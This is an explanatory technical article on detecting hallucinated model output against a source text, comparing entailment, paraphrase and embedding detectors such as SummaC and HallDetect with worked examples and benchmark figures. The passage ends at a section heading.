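# Entailment, paraphrase and embedding models as detectors of hallucinated text against a source

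## What it means for an output to depart from its source

When a language model summarises an article, translates a letter or answers a question from a set of documents, readers expect the output to contain only what the source text supports. The output often includes unsupported content, which researchers call *hallucination*. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) points to medicine as a field where hallucination could do harm, for instance when a machine-written summary of a patient's form contains something the form does not.

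Comparing every output with its source by hand takes a long time, so developers use a second model, usually far smaller than the one that wrote the text. This model reads the source and the output and gives a support score, which is high when the source seems to support the output. Developers flag every output that scores below a chosen threshold. Three kinds of model can be used for scoring. Natural-language-inference (NLI) models estimate whether one text follows from another. Paraphrase classifiers estimate whether two texts mean the same thing. Sentence-embedding models turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together.

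### Support and truth

Support is a relation between an output and its source, so it doesn't depend on whether the output is true. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of detection methods on 11 datasets, counts a text as consistent only if all the factual information in it agrees with the source. In an example provided with Vectara's *hallucination evaluation model*, an open detector that scores support from 0 to 1, the source is "The capital of France is Berlin" and the output is "The capital of France is Paris". The model returns 0.01, which is correct even though the output is true, because nothing in the source supports it. An output that repeated the mistake about Berlin would be faithful to the source even though it is false.

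In practice the question comes up mostly when the output adds something true. *SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of machine-written summaries, describes a summary as "accurate but inconsistent" if it adds correct background that is missing from the article. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag such a summary. *TRUE* argues for flagging it because truth about the world depends on the knowledge and beliefs of whoever judges it, while agreement with a given text is a better-defined task. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) sees no reason to forbid machines from adding background knowledge, provided it is true, since good human summaries also draw on it.

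They had three annotators check five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four written by machines and one by the BBC's journalists. About 77% of the journalists' summaries contained something the article did not support. One correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, though the year isn't in the article. The machines' summaries had hallucinations about as often (73% to 79%), but roughly nine in ten of those hallucinations were false. Rejecting every unsupported addition in the machines' summaries would therefore discard little that was true, and Laban and colleagues gave this as their reason for putting true and false additions under one label.

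That reason applies to the systems of 2020. Even in that study, the one system pretrained on a large body of general text produced the most unsupported but true summaries, 7.8% compared with at most 5.4% for the other three. Vectara now describes true but unsupported statements as a common error in systems that retrieve documents and answer from them, since the model may fall back on what it learned in training. A flag on a current model's output is probably weaker evidence of falsehood than it was in 2020, though it is still evidence that the source does not support the statement.

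Terminology also varies between papers. Ji and colleagues reserve "faithfulness" for agreement with the source and "factuality" for agreement with the world, but they note that other researchers measure "factuality" against the source. *TRUE* uses "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" interchangeably.

### Contradicting the source and adding to it

An *intrinsic* error contradicts the source, while an *extrinsic* error adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Ji and colleagues give an intrinsic example in which an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary dates it to 2021. In their extrinsic example, the article mentions that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started, and the summary states that China has started such trials, which the article neither confirms nor rules out. Either kind of error can be true.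 The journalist's "2016" was a true extrinsic error, and *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a true intrinsic one, in which the source wrongly dates Google's founding to 2001 and the answer gives the correct year, 1998.

Maynez and colleagues had classified errors a little differently, by where the erroneous material came from. One of their systems described Sadiq Khan as a "former London mayor". The article named Khan and discussed the office, but did not confirm that he had held it. They classed the phrase as intrinsic because the system had misused material from the source. Under the definition based on contradiction, it looks more like an addition.

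*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for large language models, made a larger change to the definitions. It classes any content the input doesn't support as *intrinsic*, including additions, and reserves *extrinsic* for text that is inconsistent with the model's training data. A changed date and an invented detail are therefore both intrinsic, and an extrinsic hallucination needs no source document. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) keeps the older ones, which also apply here.

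In machine translation, "hallucination" has a still narrower meaning. According to Ji and colleagues, most work in that field reserves the term for output completely disconnected from the source. A translation with one wrong number may therefore be a mistranslation under that definition but a hallucination under the one used for summaries.

### One source, four outputs

NLI rests on the idea of *textual entailment*, which is looser than logical proof. *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis, 2009) defines one text as entailing another if a person who reads and trusts the first would infer that the second is most likely true. Entailment can hold in only one direction. When it holds in both, the texts are paraphrases. An NLI model labels a pair of texts, the premise and the hypothesis, as entailment, contradiction, or neutral (neither of the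 two). For hallucination detection, the source is the premise and the output is the hypothesis.

Take an invented source: "The Alder Street library reopened on Monday after a nine-month renovation that cost $2 million."

| Output | Does the source entail it? | Do the two mean the same? | Are they about the same thing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened: "The Alder Street library reopened on Monday." | Yes | No | Yes |
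| Reworded: "After nine months of renovation at a cost of $2 million, the library on Alder Street opened again on Monday." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changed number: "The Alder Street library reopened on Monday after a nine-month renovation that cost $5 million." | No (contradiction) | No | Yes |
| Added detail: "The Alder Street library, built in 1931, reopened on Monday after a nine-month renovation that cost $2 million." | No (neutral) | No | Yes |

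Only the entailment question separates the two faithful outputs from the two hallucinated ones. A test of sameness rejects the shortened version because nobody could recover the renovation or its price from it, but summaries are meant to leave things out. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis give a real example, in which a human editor cut a news sentence saying that a mother superior "will attend the hearing on Friday" to "will attend". The original entails the cut version, but the two are not paraphrases. A test of topic passes all four outputs, including the one with the $5 million figure. The wrong figure might lower a similarity score slightly, but a thorough and faithful rewording might lower it more.

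Entailment also depends on direction. The version with "built in 1931" entails the source because it contains everything in the source, but the source does not entail that version. If a developer gave an NLI model the texts in the wrong order, the model would accept the addition and reject the shortening if it judged entailment correctly. Order also affects the score from Vectara's detector, which returns 0.65 when "I am in California" is the source and "I am in United States" is the output, and 0.13 when the two are swapped.

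To accept the California pair, a reader has to know that California is in the United States. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis make room for such knowledge in a logical version of their definition. Write T for the meaning of the first text, H for the meaning of the second, and B for the background knowledge that all users of the language share. Then the first text entails the second when

(T ∧ B) ⊨ H,

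that is, when T and B together logically imply H. "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" entails "Mona Lisa is the work of Leonardo da Vinci" once B contains the rule that whatever someone paints is that person's work.

How much belongs in B is a matter of judgement. Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting the two, and they count a summary containing "President Obama" as hallucinated. Someone who treats Obama's office as common knowledge would call the same summary entailed. Support is much harder to separate from truth here than in the Paris example, and human annotators can reasonably disagree about such cases.

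### How a model turns two texts into a score

Detectors of all three kinds mostly build on the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, and use it in one of two ways. One is the *cross-encoder*, which reads the source and output as a single sequence with a separator between them. At each layer, the network's attention mechanism can relate any word in one text to any word in the other. A small final layer then produces a single score or, in an NLI model, probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction. Most detectors use only the entailment probability as the support score.

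A *bi-encoder* processes each text alone. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, a widely used design, average the network's output vectors over a whole sentence to obtain one vector of fixed length, the sentence embedding. The score for two texts with embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Swapping u and v does not change it, so a plain cosine gives the California pair the same score in both directions.

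A bi-encoder needs less computation than a cross-encoder because it runs the network once per text rather than once per pair. Reimers and Gurevych estimated that finding the two most similar sentences among 10,000 would take a cross-encoder about 65 hours on one graphics processor, because it would have to process 49,995,000 pairs. A bi-encoder embedded the sentences in about 5 seconds and compared the vectors in about a hundredth of a second. The saving is much smaller when checking a single document. For a source of 40 sentences and a summary of 5, a cross-encoder processes 200 pairs and a bi-encoder processes 45 texts. The saving grows when many outputs draw on the same source, since a developer can store the source's vectors and reuse them.

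A bi-encoder takes less compute than a cross-encoder but can't compare two sentences word by word. Reimers and Gurevych tested both designs on pairs of arguments from online debates about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, which people had rated for similarity. When the training data covered all three topics, the larger models ordered the pairs about equally well. Their rank correlation with the human ratings, where 100 is perfect agreement, was 76.4 for the cross-encoder and 75.9 for the bi-encoder. On a topic absent from training, the figures fell to 60.3 and 53.1, a larger drop for the bi-encoder. A cross-encoder can still line up the words of two sentences on an unfamiliar subject, whereas a bi-encoder has to place each sentence sensibly in its vector space without access to the other. These results apply only loosely to hallucination, because the ratings measured similarity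 of argument.

Developers can also combine embedding and NLI models. The Sentence Transformers documentation page *Cross-Encoders* describes the usual arrangement in search engines, where a bi-encoder picks out perhaps 100 promising candidates and a cross-encoder scores only those. A hallucination detector could similarly use embeddings to find the source sentences relevant to a statement and an NLI model to check whether they support it.

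### Measuring a detector

Suppose people have checked 100 outputs against their sources and found 20 of them hallucinated. A detector with a fixed threshold gives these counts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Faithful | 10 | 70 | 80 |

The common measures all come from these four numbers.

| Measure | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of hallucinated outputs that the detector flags | 15/20 = 75% |
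| False positive rate | Share of faithful outputs that the detector flags | 10/80 = 12.5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged outputs that really are hallucinated | 15/25 = 60% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of recall and the share of faithful outputs passed | (75% + 87.5%) / 2 = 81.25% |

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 85% here. A detector that passed every output would score 80% without catching any unfaithful ones, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing. Laban and colleagues chose balanced accuracy because the share of faithful summaries in their six datasets ranged from 6.6% to 90.6%. Precision and F1 also change with that share, even if a detector's recall and false positive rate stay fixed.

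AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, can be computed without choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful output gets a higher support score than a randomly chosen hallucinated one. If two hallucinated outputs score 0.2 and 0.6, and three faithful ones score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the faithful output scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 0.5 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1. A high AUROC shows that a good threshold may exist but doesn't identify it.

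Comparing published figures also requires checking which class is "positive", because datasets differ. Laban and colleagues count faithful summaries as positive, while *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) and *HalluScan* (2026) count hallucinated outputs. With the counts above, making "faithful" the positive class raises precision from 60% to 93% (70/75) and F1 from 0.67 to 0.90, even though the detector is unchanged. A "false positive" then means a missed hallucination. Balanced accuracy and AUROC are the same either way. Scores also differ in direction. A higher score means a higher risk of hallucination in *OpenHalDet* (2026), but better-supported text in Vectara's detector.

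From here on, hallucinated outputs are the positive class, so a false positive is a faithful output that a detector flags. A higher score means that the source supports the output better. Results published under the opposite convention are converted to match.

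## Entailment models: does the source imply the output?

The simplest way to turn an existing NLI model into a detector is to use its entailment probability as the support score. The first researchers to try this got poor results.

### Early failures

A summarisation system usually drafts many candidate summaries of an article and outputs the one it rates most probable. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) instead chose the candidate that an NLI model scored as best supported by the article. They tested five NLI models on 107 news articles, each with five candidate summaries, of which crowd workers had judged at least one correct and at least one incorrect. The system's own first choice was incorrect for 42.1% of these articles. The most accurate NLI model, built on the early transformer BERT, reduced that to 28.0%. Two older networks reduced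 it by three or four percentage points, and the other two raised it, one of them to 51.4%, about the same as choosing at random.

They then re-ranked the summaries of 100 new articles with ESIM, one of the older networks that had helped a little. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. Re-ranking replaced an incorrect summary with a correct one in 11 cases and did the reverse in 14. A net loss of three summaries is too small to show that NLI does harm in general, but the test did not show the improvement they had hoped for.

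In one example from Falke and colleagues, the source sentence describes a home built for Malcolm Fraser, a former Australian prime minister, which opened for inspection a day after he died. A summariser wrongly turned this into "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five NLI models gave this sentence an entailment probability of at least 96%. Nearly every word in it appears in the source, and Falke and colleagues suspected that the models relied on such overlap. They also pointed out that the models had been trained on text unlike news.

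In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), Kryściński, McCann and colleagues tested NLI as a yes-or-no detector. They trained BERT on MNLI, a large NLI dataset drawn from several genres of text, and gave it 503 summary sentences, each with the full news article as premise. Its balanced accuracy was 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Training it instead on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, gave 52.1%. They attributed the low accuracy partly to differences between the training texts and news articles.

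Another weakness of their set-up was that they removed every neutral example before training, so the model only saw hypotheses that the premise either entailed or contradicted. A summary with an invented detail fits neither class, so the model could not have learned from the training data how to handle it.

### Sentence pairs instead of whole documents

Laban and colleagues offered a different explanation: researchers had given the models text of the wrong length. NLI datasets mostly pair one sentence with another, but when a detector uses a whole article as the premise, the model receives dozens of sentences at once. In their pilot experiments, NLI models failed on documents of 50 sentences or more.

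Their own detector, which shares the name SummaC with their benchmark, splits both texts into sentences. It runs an NLI model on every pair of a source sentence and an output sentence, and collects the entailment probabilities in a matrix. Their example has four source sentences and three output sentences:

| | Output sentence 1 | Output sentence 2 | Output sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
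| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Column maximum** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The document's second sentence supports the summary's first sentence, and its third supports the summary's second. Nothing in the document supports the summary's last sentence, which is a hallucination. When Laban and colleagues ran an NLI model once on the whole document and the whole summary, it returned an entailment probability of 0.91, so the summary would have passed most thresholds.

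To turn the matrix into one number, SummaC first takes the maximum of each column, because a single supporting source sentence is enough. It then takes the mean of those maxima. Writing E(i, j) for the probability that source sentence i entails output sentence j, the support score for an output of N sentences is

support = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ E(i, j).

Here that gives (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67. Without the third output sentence the score would be 0.985.

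Falke and colleagues had already used this formula in 2019, so whole-document input can't explain their failure. Their NLI models were probably too weak. When Laban and colleagues used one of the same older designs in SummaC, it reached 56.9% balanced accuracy, while a large transformer trained on the same dataset reached 66.6%. Input length is a much better explanation for the result of Kryściński and colleagues.

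### Mean, minimum or histogram

A mean of 0.67 is an improvement on 0.91, but it still understates the problem. One of the three sentences has no support, yet the summary gets the same score as one whose sentences all scored 0.67. Averaging hides an unsupported sentence even more in longer outputs. If nine sentences score 0.98 and a tenth scores 0.04, the mean is 0.89, and a threshold that catches this output will also flag many faithful ones.

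Taking the minimum of the column maxima avoids this. The example then scores 0.04, and so does the ten-sentence output. This matches the definition of a faithful output, in which every sentence needs support. But one mistake by the NLI model is enough to flag a faithful output. Suppose the model wrongly gives a low score to 5% of supported sentences, independently of each other. The minimum would then be low for about 14% of faithful outputs with three sentences and about 54% of those with 15.

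Laban and colleagues compared the options on their benchmark. Taking the maximum over source sentences and then the mean over output sentences gave 72.1% balanced accuracy. Replacing the mean with the minimum gave 68.8%. Replacing it with the maximum, which scores each summary by its best-supported sentence, gave 69.1%, surprisingly high for a rule that ignores every other sentence. Many of the benchmark's summaries are only one sentence long, and all three rules give those the same score, which probably narrows the gaps. The choice on the source side mattered more. Averaging over both source and output sentences gave only 62.8%, because most sentences in an article are unrelated to any particular statement in the summary.

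The maximum also has a weakness, because it depends on a single number. If the NLI model wrongly gives 0.95 to one unrelated source sentence, the output sentence scores at least 0.95 whatever the rest of the article contains. Laban and colleagues built a second version of SummaC that uses the whole column to address this. It counts how many of the column's probabilities fall into each of several equal-width bins. With five bins, the first column of the example becomes [2, 0, 1, 0, 1], because two values are below 0.2, one is between 0.4 and 0.6, and one is above 0.8. The third column becomes [4, 0, 0, 0, 0].

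A small learned layer then multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results to score the sentence. The real detector uses 50 bins, so it has only about 50 weights to learn. Laban and colleagues trained it on 10,000 of the artificial examples that Kryściński and colleagues had made by altering sentences from news articles. This histogram version reached 74.4%. It makes each sentence's score more reliable, but it still averages the scores at the end, so it can still miss a bad sentence among good ones.

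### Tests on six news datasets

All six datasets in the benchmark contain news summaries. CoGenSumm comes from Falke and colleagues, XSumFaith from Maynez and colleagues, and FactCC from Kryściński and colleagues. The figures below are balanced accuracies in percent, with a threshold chosen separately for each dataset.

| Dataset | Whole-document NLI | SummaC, maximum then mean | SummaC, histogram |
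|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 57.6 | 70.4 | 64.7 |
| XSumFaith | 57.5 | 58.4 | 66.4 |
| Polytope | 61.0 | 62.0 | 62.7 |
| FactCC | 61.3 | 83.8 | 89.5 |
| SummEval | 66.6 | 78.7 | 81.7 |
| FRANK | 63.6 | 79.0 | 81.6 |
| **Average** | **61.3** | **72.1** | **74.4** |

The best method without an NLI model, which generates questions and compares the answers found in the two texts, averaged 69.4%. SummaC was also about 19 times as fast, processing roughly 430 documents a minute on one GPU. Whole-document NLI, which runs the model once per summary, processed 6,200 a minute.

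Results varied widely between datasets. On FactCC, where NLI had barely beaten guessing in 2019, the histogram version was right almost nine times in ten, though its training examples came from the same project, which gave it an advantage. On XSumFaith and Polytope, splitting into sentences improved on whole-document NLI by only a point. Each XSumFaith summary is a single sentence, and often no one sentence of the article contains everything in it.

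The comparison between 61.3% and 72.1% also mixes two changes. The whole-document detector used an NLI model trained on MNLI alone, while SummaC used one trained on MNLI and VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset in which slightly different pieces of evidence lead to different verdicts on a claim. Laban and colleagues separated the two in a further experiment, shown here for the version that takes the maximum and then the mean:

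| Source cut into | Output cut into | Trained on MNLI | Trained on MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | Whole text | 56.4 | 72.1 |
| Whole text | Sentences | 57.4 | 73.1 |
| Paragraphs | Sentences | 65.2 | 72.6 |
| Pairs of sentences | Sentences | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Sentences | Sentences | 70.3 | 72.1 |
| Sentences | Whole text | 58.7 | 68.4 |

Splitting both texts into sentences raised balanced accuracy by 14 points for the model trained on MNLI alone. It made no difference for the other model, which scored 72.1% either way. The two models also had different architectures, so training data may not be the only reason. Still, the failure on long premises depended on the model, and the better model had little of this problem on articles of this length. Both models did worse when the source was split into sentences but the summary was left whole (bottom row), because a single source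 sentence can rarely entail a whole summary. The pieces of the source should therefore be at least as large as the pieces of the output.

Training data also mattered with sentence pairs. With the histogram version and large transformers, a model trained on SNLI reached 62.4%, one trained on MNLI 73.0%, one trained on VitaminC 72.8%, and one trained on both MNLI and VitaminC 74.4%. SNLI's sentences come from image captions, which have little in common with news. Adding more data did not always help. A model trained on SNLI, MNLI and ANLI (examples written to fool NLI models) scored 71.7%, lower than the model trained on MNLI alone.

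Later work suggests that strong NLI models can handle whole documents, at least short ones. In *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023) ran a newer NLI model once per output on nine datasets from the *TRUE* comparison. Its average AUROC was 79.8 (out of 100), close to the 81.4 of SummaC, which needs a separate run for every pair of source and output sentences.

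### Why neutral counts as unsupported

In ordinary NLI, a "neutral" label doesn't indicate a problem, but in hallucination detection it has to count against the output. A detector that flagged only contradictions would miss almost any invented detail, such as the "built in 1931" added to the library summary. Falke and colleagues made the same point about summaries, whose entire content should follow from the article. *Chain of Natural Language Inference for Reducing Large Language Model Ungrounded Hallucinations* (2023) treats neutral and contradicted sentences as hallucinations. *CLATTER* (2025) breaks each claim into sub-claims and rejects the whole claim if even one is neutral.

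A detector that uses the entailment probability as its support score follows this rule automatically. The three probabilities sum to 1, so any probability assigned to neutral or contradiction lowers the score. But the score doesn't distinguish between those two labels. If a model gives an output 2% entailment, the score is the same whether the other 98% is neutral or contradiction.

It is less clear whether that distinction helps. Laban and colleagues trained the histogram version on different combinations of the entailment, contradiction and neutral probabilities. Adding contradiction to entailment raised balanced accuracy from 72.6% to 73.0% with an MNLI model and from 69.2% to 70.2% with an ANLI model, but lowered it from 74.4% to 74.0% with their best model. The neutral probability was the least useful on its own, with balanced accuracy between 55.8% and 71.2%.

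Steen and colleagues gained more from a simpler formula, which subtracts the contradiction probability from the entailment probability. The score runs from −1 for a clear contradiction, through about 0 for a neutral output, to 1 for clear entailment. This change alone raised average AUROC by 1.9 points. Most of the gain came from two dialogue datasets, where AUROC rose by 9.1 and 6.5 points. It fell by about a point on two other datasets.

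Their explanation also shows that treating neutral outputs as hallucinations flags many faithful ones. The model gave about 2,700 faithful outputs an entailment probability near zero. It labelled almost all of these neutral, whereas nearly all the outputs it labelled as contradictions were unfaithful. A contradiction label is therefore strong evidence of hallucination, much stronger than a neutral label. Ranking neutral outputs above contradicted ones uses this difference, but a threshold strict enough to catch invented details will still flag many faithful outputs.

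Some of these false positives come from a mismatch between NLI and the way people judge conversation. In one dataset the source compares American pancakes with Scotch pancakes, and the reply is "yes, i love american pancakes, they are like scotch pancakes". Human annotators accepted the reply because the source supports its factual part, but the source does not entail that the speaker loves pancakes. Steen and colleagues added similar phrases to NLI training examples without changing the labels, so that the model would learn to ignore them. Together with the subtraction and averaging over 15 slightly randomised runs, this raised average AUROC from 79.8 to 83.2.

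### Claims that draw on several source sentences

Comparing sentence by sentence assumes that the support for each statement is in a single source sentence. A source might read, "Mara Lind runs the Alder Street library. She opened a second branch in May." The output "The head of the Alder Street library opened a second branch in May" is faithful, but neither source sentence entails it. The first doesn't mention the branch, and the second doesn't identify "she". Both pairs should be classified as neutral, so even the higher of the two entailment scores should be low. Kryściński and colleagues had given this as a reason for checking summaries against the full article.

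Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024), in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, matched the words of summary sentences to source sentences and estimated that between 18% and 48% of summary sentences, depending on the dataset, combined material from more than one source sentence. In at least half of those cases, the source sentences did not fit within a window of five sentences. They were spread over 15 sentences or more in 64% of the cases from US government reports and 71% of those from chemistry papers. This spread may be why using pairs of neighbouring sentences helped SummaC so little.

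When a summary sentence combines material, the relevant source sentences are also harder to find. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a summary sentence reports that Lufthansa has begun a new legal challenge to a pilots' strike and that the strike could cancel more than 1,000 flights. The article mentions the legal challenge but doesn't give that number of flights. None of ten source sentences had a rescaled entailment score above 0.61 for the whole summary sentence. After Zhang and colleagues split the summary sentence in two, the article's opening sentence scored 7.81 for the part about the legal challenge, and no source sentence scored above 1.74 for the part about cancellations.

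Zhang and colleagues' method, InFusE, chooses how many source sentences to include in the premise for each hypothesis. It ranks the source sentences by how strongly each one entails the hypothesis plus how strongly the hypothesis entails it, so that a sentence supporting only part of the hypothesis also ranks high. It then adds sentences to the premise one at a time and reruns the NLI model after each. As long as the neutral probability falls, the new sentences are helping the model decide between entailment and contradiction. When it stops falling, InFusE keeps the entailment probability from the previous step. Zhang and colleagues found that this worked better than existing NLI methods across their benchmarks, and that splitting summary sentences into simpler ones helped on every type of summary they tested.

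Another remedy is to use larger pieces of the source. Lattimer, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents*, divided the source into chunks of 512 tokens (word pieces), scored each output sentence against every chunk, and kept the highest score. Their detector, SCALE, prompts Flan-T5, a general language model, to judge whether the chunk implies the sentence, and computes the score from the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no". They tested it on summaries of 52 television scripts. The scripts averaged about 6,000 tokens, and people, places and events recurred across hundreds of short lines of dialogue.

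On these scripts, the histogram version of SummaC had an AUROC of 50.9 out of 100, no better than random, and another detector based on sentence pairs scored 42.2. SCALE scored 76.1. It also used a different model, so chunk size can't account for the whole gap. But when Lattimer and colleagues varied only the chunk size, AUROC rose steeply up to about 1,000 tokens, and running time fell because there were fewer pairs to score. The dataset lists only 58 inconsistent sentences, so the exact figures are uncertain, though a 25-point difference is hard to attribute to chance.

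The best premise length depends on the NLI model and the source. Sentence pairs work well when the model was trained on short texts and the summary stays close to the article's wording. They work poorly for scripts and long reports, because the evidence for one statement may be spread across distant sentences.

### Splitting the output into claims

An output sentence can also contain several statements, only some of which the source supports. Many recent detectors therefore split the output into *claims*, short sentences that each state a single fact, and check them separately. *HalluScan* has a language model extract the claims, finds the most relevant source passage for each, and averages the entailment probabilities. Averaging can still hide an unsupported claim, since one invented claim among ten lowers the average by at most a tenth.

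*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes HallDetect, a detector that combines claim splitting with a much stricter rule. It works in four steps.

First, a language model of 7 to 9 billion parameters lists the claims in the output. Its instructions are to copy each claim as written, even if it looks wrong, because correcting a claim would hide the error. It lists at most ten claims, so some statements in a long output may go unchecked.

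HallDetect then splits the source at five scales: the whole text, halves, quarters, eighths and sixteenths. This gives at most 31 overlapping chunks for a document of any length. The large chunks are used to check claims whose evidence is spread across the source, and the small ones make a single contradicting sentence easier to detect.

In the third step, an NLI model with 435 million parameters compares each claim with every chunk. HallDetect takes the highest entailment probability and the highest contradiction probability, which may come from different chunks, and subtracts one from the other:

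score(c) = maxₖ P(entailment | k, c) − maxₖ P(contradiction | k, c),

where c is the claim and k runs over the chunks. The subtraction is the one Steen and colleagues used, here with separate maxima.

Finally, HallDetect combines the scores of the n claims into a support score for the whole output by taking their geometric mean, the nth root of their product. Low scores pull down a geometric mean more than they pull down an ordinary mean. If any claim scores zero or less, the support score is zero. HallDetect flags outputs with a support score of 0.5 or lower.

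Oukelmoun and colleagues illustrate this with an invented news story about a city transit plan and probabilities chosen for the purpose:

| Claim in the output | Highest entailment | Highest contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved a $4.2 million plan to extend the light-rail line. | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Mayor Ortiz opposed the expansion. | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.68 |
| The new stations will feature underground parking. | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.15 |

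In the source, the mayor praises the plan, so the second claim contradicts it. The source doesn't mention parking, so the third claim is an addition. Either claim alone is enough to flag the output, and the table shows a human reviewer which sentences to check.

Oukelmoun and colleagues describe the rule as one under which a single confidently contradicted claim flags the whole response, but the formula does not require a confident contradiction. The parking claim fails on a contradiction probability of only 0.21, which came from an unrelated sentence about bus routes. If that value had been 0.02, the claim would have scored +0.04 and avoided the automatic flag. The result would then depend on the number of other claims. With two others at 0.89, the geometric mean is 0.32 and the output is still flagged, but with nine others it is 0.65 and the output passes. A small change in the contradiction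 probability from an irrelevant sentence can therefore determine whether HallDetect catches an invented detail in a long output.

The results below are ranges because HallDetect was tested with three different language models for extracting claims. The baseline is the same NLI model run once on the whole source and output.

| Dataset | F1, whole-document NLI | F1, HallDetect | Precision, HallDetect | Recall, HallDetect |
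|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS-CNN/DM (news summaries) | 0.64 | 0.73–0.77 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.96–1.00 |
| FalseSum (summaries with planted errors) | 0.47 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.86–0.95 |
| TofuEval (dialogue summaries) | 0.29 | 0.33–0.36 | 0.21–0.22 | 0.82–0.95 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical answers) | 0.43 | 0.46–0.67 | 0.31–0.51 | 0.89–0.98 |

HallDetect misses few hallucinations but flags many faithful outputs. On the news summaries, it caught at least 96% of the hallucinations with a precision of about 0.6, while whole-document NLI caught only 52% with a precision of 0.83. On the dialogue summaries, nearly four in five of HallDetect's flags were wrong, which Oukelmoun and colleagues accept is not good enough for practical use.

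PubMedQA is the one benchmark on which Oukelmoun and colleagues do not claim that HallDetect performed best. A simple comparison of source and output embeddings reached an F1 of 0.60. HallDetect scored 0.46 when Mistral-7B extracted the claims, 0.63 with Gemma 2 and 0.67 with Llama 3.1. The NLI model and the threshold were the same each time, so the difference must come from the extracted claims. They suggest that the competing methods benefited from medical knowledge acquired in pretraining, which could help a model recognise plausible statements without checking them against the source.

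These results are weak evidence for claim splitting itself. HallDetect divides both the source and the output differently from whole-document NLI, and Oukelmoun and colleagues did not test the two changes separately or compare their detector with SummaC. They also report F1 at a single threshold and no AUROC. When hallucinations are common, F1 favours a detector that flags a lot of text. The language models they used date from 2024.

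Research on splitting alone has produced mixed results. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that the benefit varies with input length and the strength of the model that checks the claims, and *MiniCheck* (2024) found no consistent gain. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) proposes that splitting helps only if each small claim has its own matching evidence and the verdicts on the small claims are reliable. Otherwise, splitting gives the detector more chances to make a mistake, and under a rule like HallDetect's, a single mistake can flag the whole output.

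The splitting step can go wrong too, though perhaps not often. *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking long answers to veterinary questions, includes a hand check of 120 text segments and the claims extracted from them. Eleven had problems, most of them minor. In five, the wording of a claim slightly changed the original meaning, and in two, a pronoun no longer had anything to refer to. Lost references are also the main weakness that Oukelmoun and colleagues found in HallDetect. A claim such as "She opposed the plan" might be true of one person in the source and false of another, and the NLI model cannot determine which person the claim refers to.

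## Paraphrase models: do source and output mean the same?

The NLI detectors described so far test in one direction only, from source to output. A paraphrase classifier tests whether two texts mean the same, which roughly amounts to testing entailment in both directions. Writing S for the source and O for the output, the output passes if

S ⊨ O and O ⊨ S.

Two texts mean the same if each entails the other. The source fails to entail the output when the output contradicts it or adds to it, so this condition covers hallucination. The output fails to entail the source when it leaves something out, which is not hallucination and is often acceptable.

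A developer can approximate a two-way test with an ordinary NLI model by running it once in each direction and keeping the lower entailment probability. In the library notice example, with invented scores, the model might give "The Alder Street library reopened on Monday" 0.97 from source to output and 0.04 from output to source. Its one-way score is 0.97 and its two-way score is 0.04. The complete rewording might get 0.96 and 0.95, so it passes both tests.

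### When sameness is the right test

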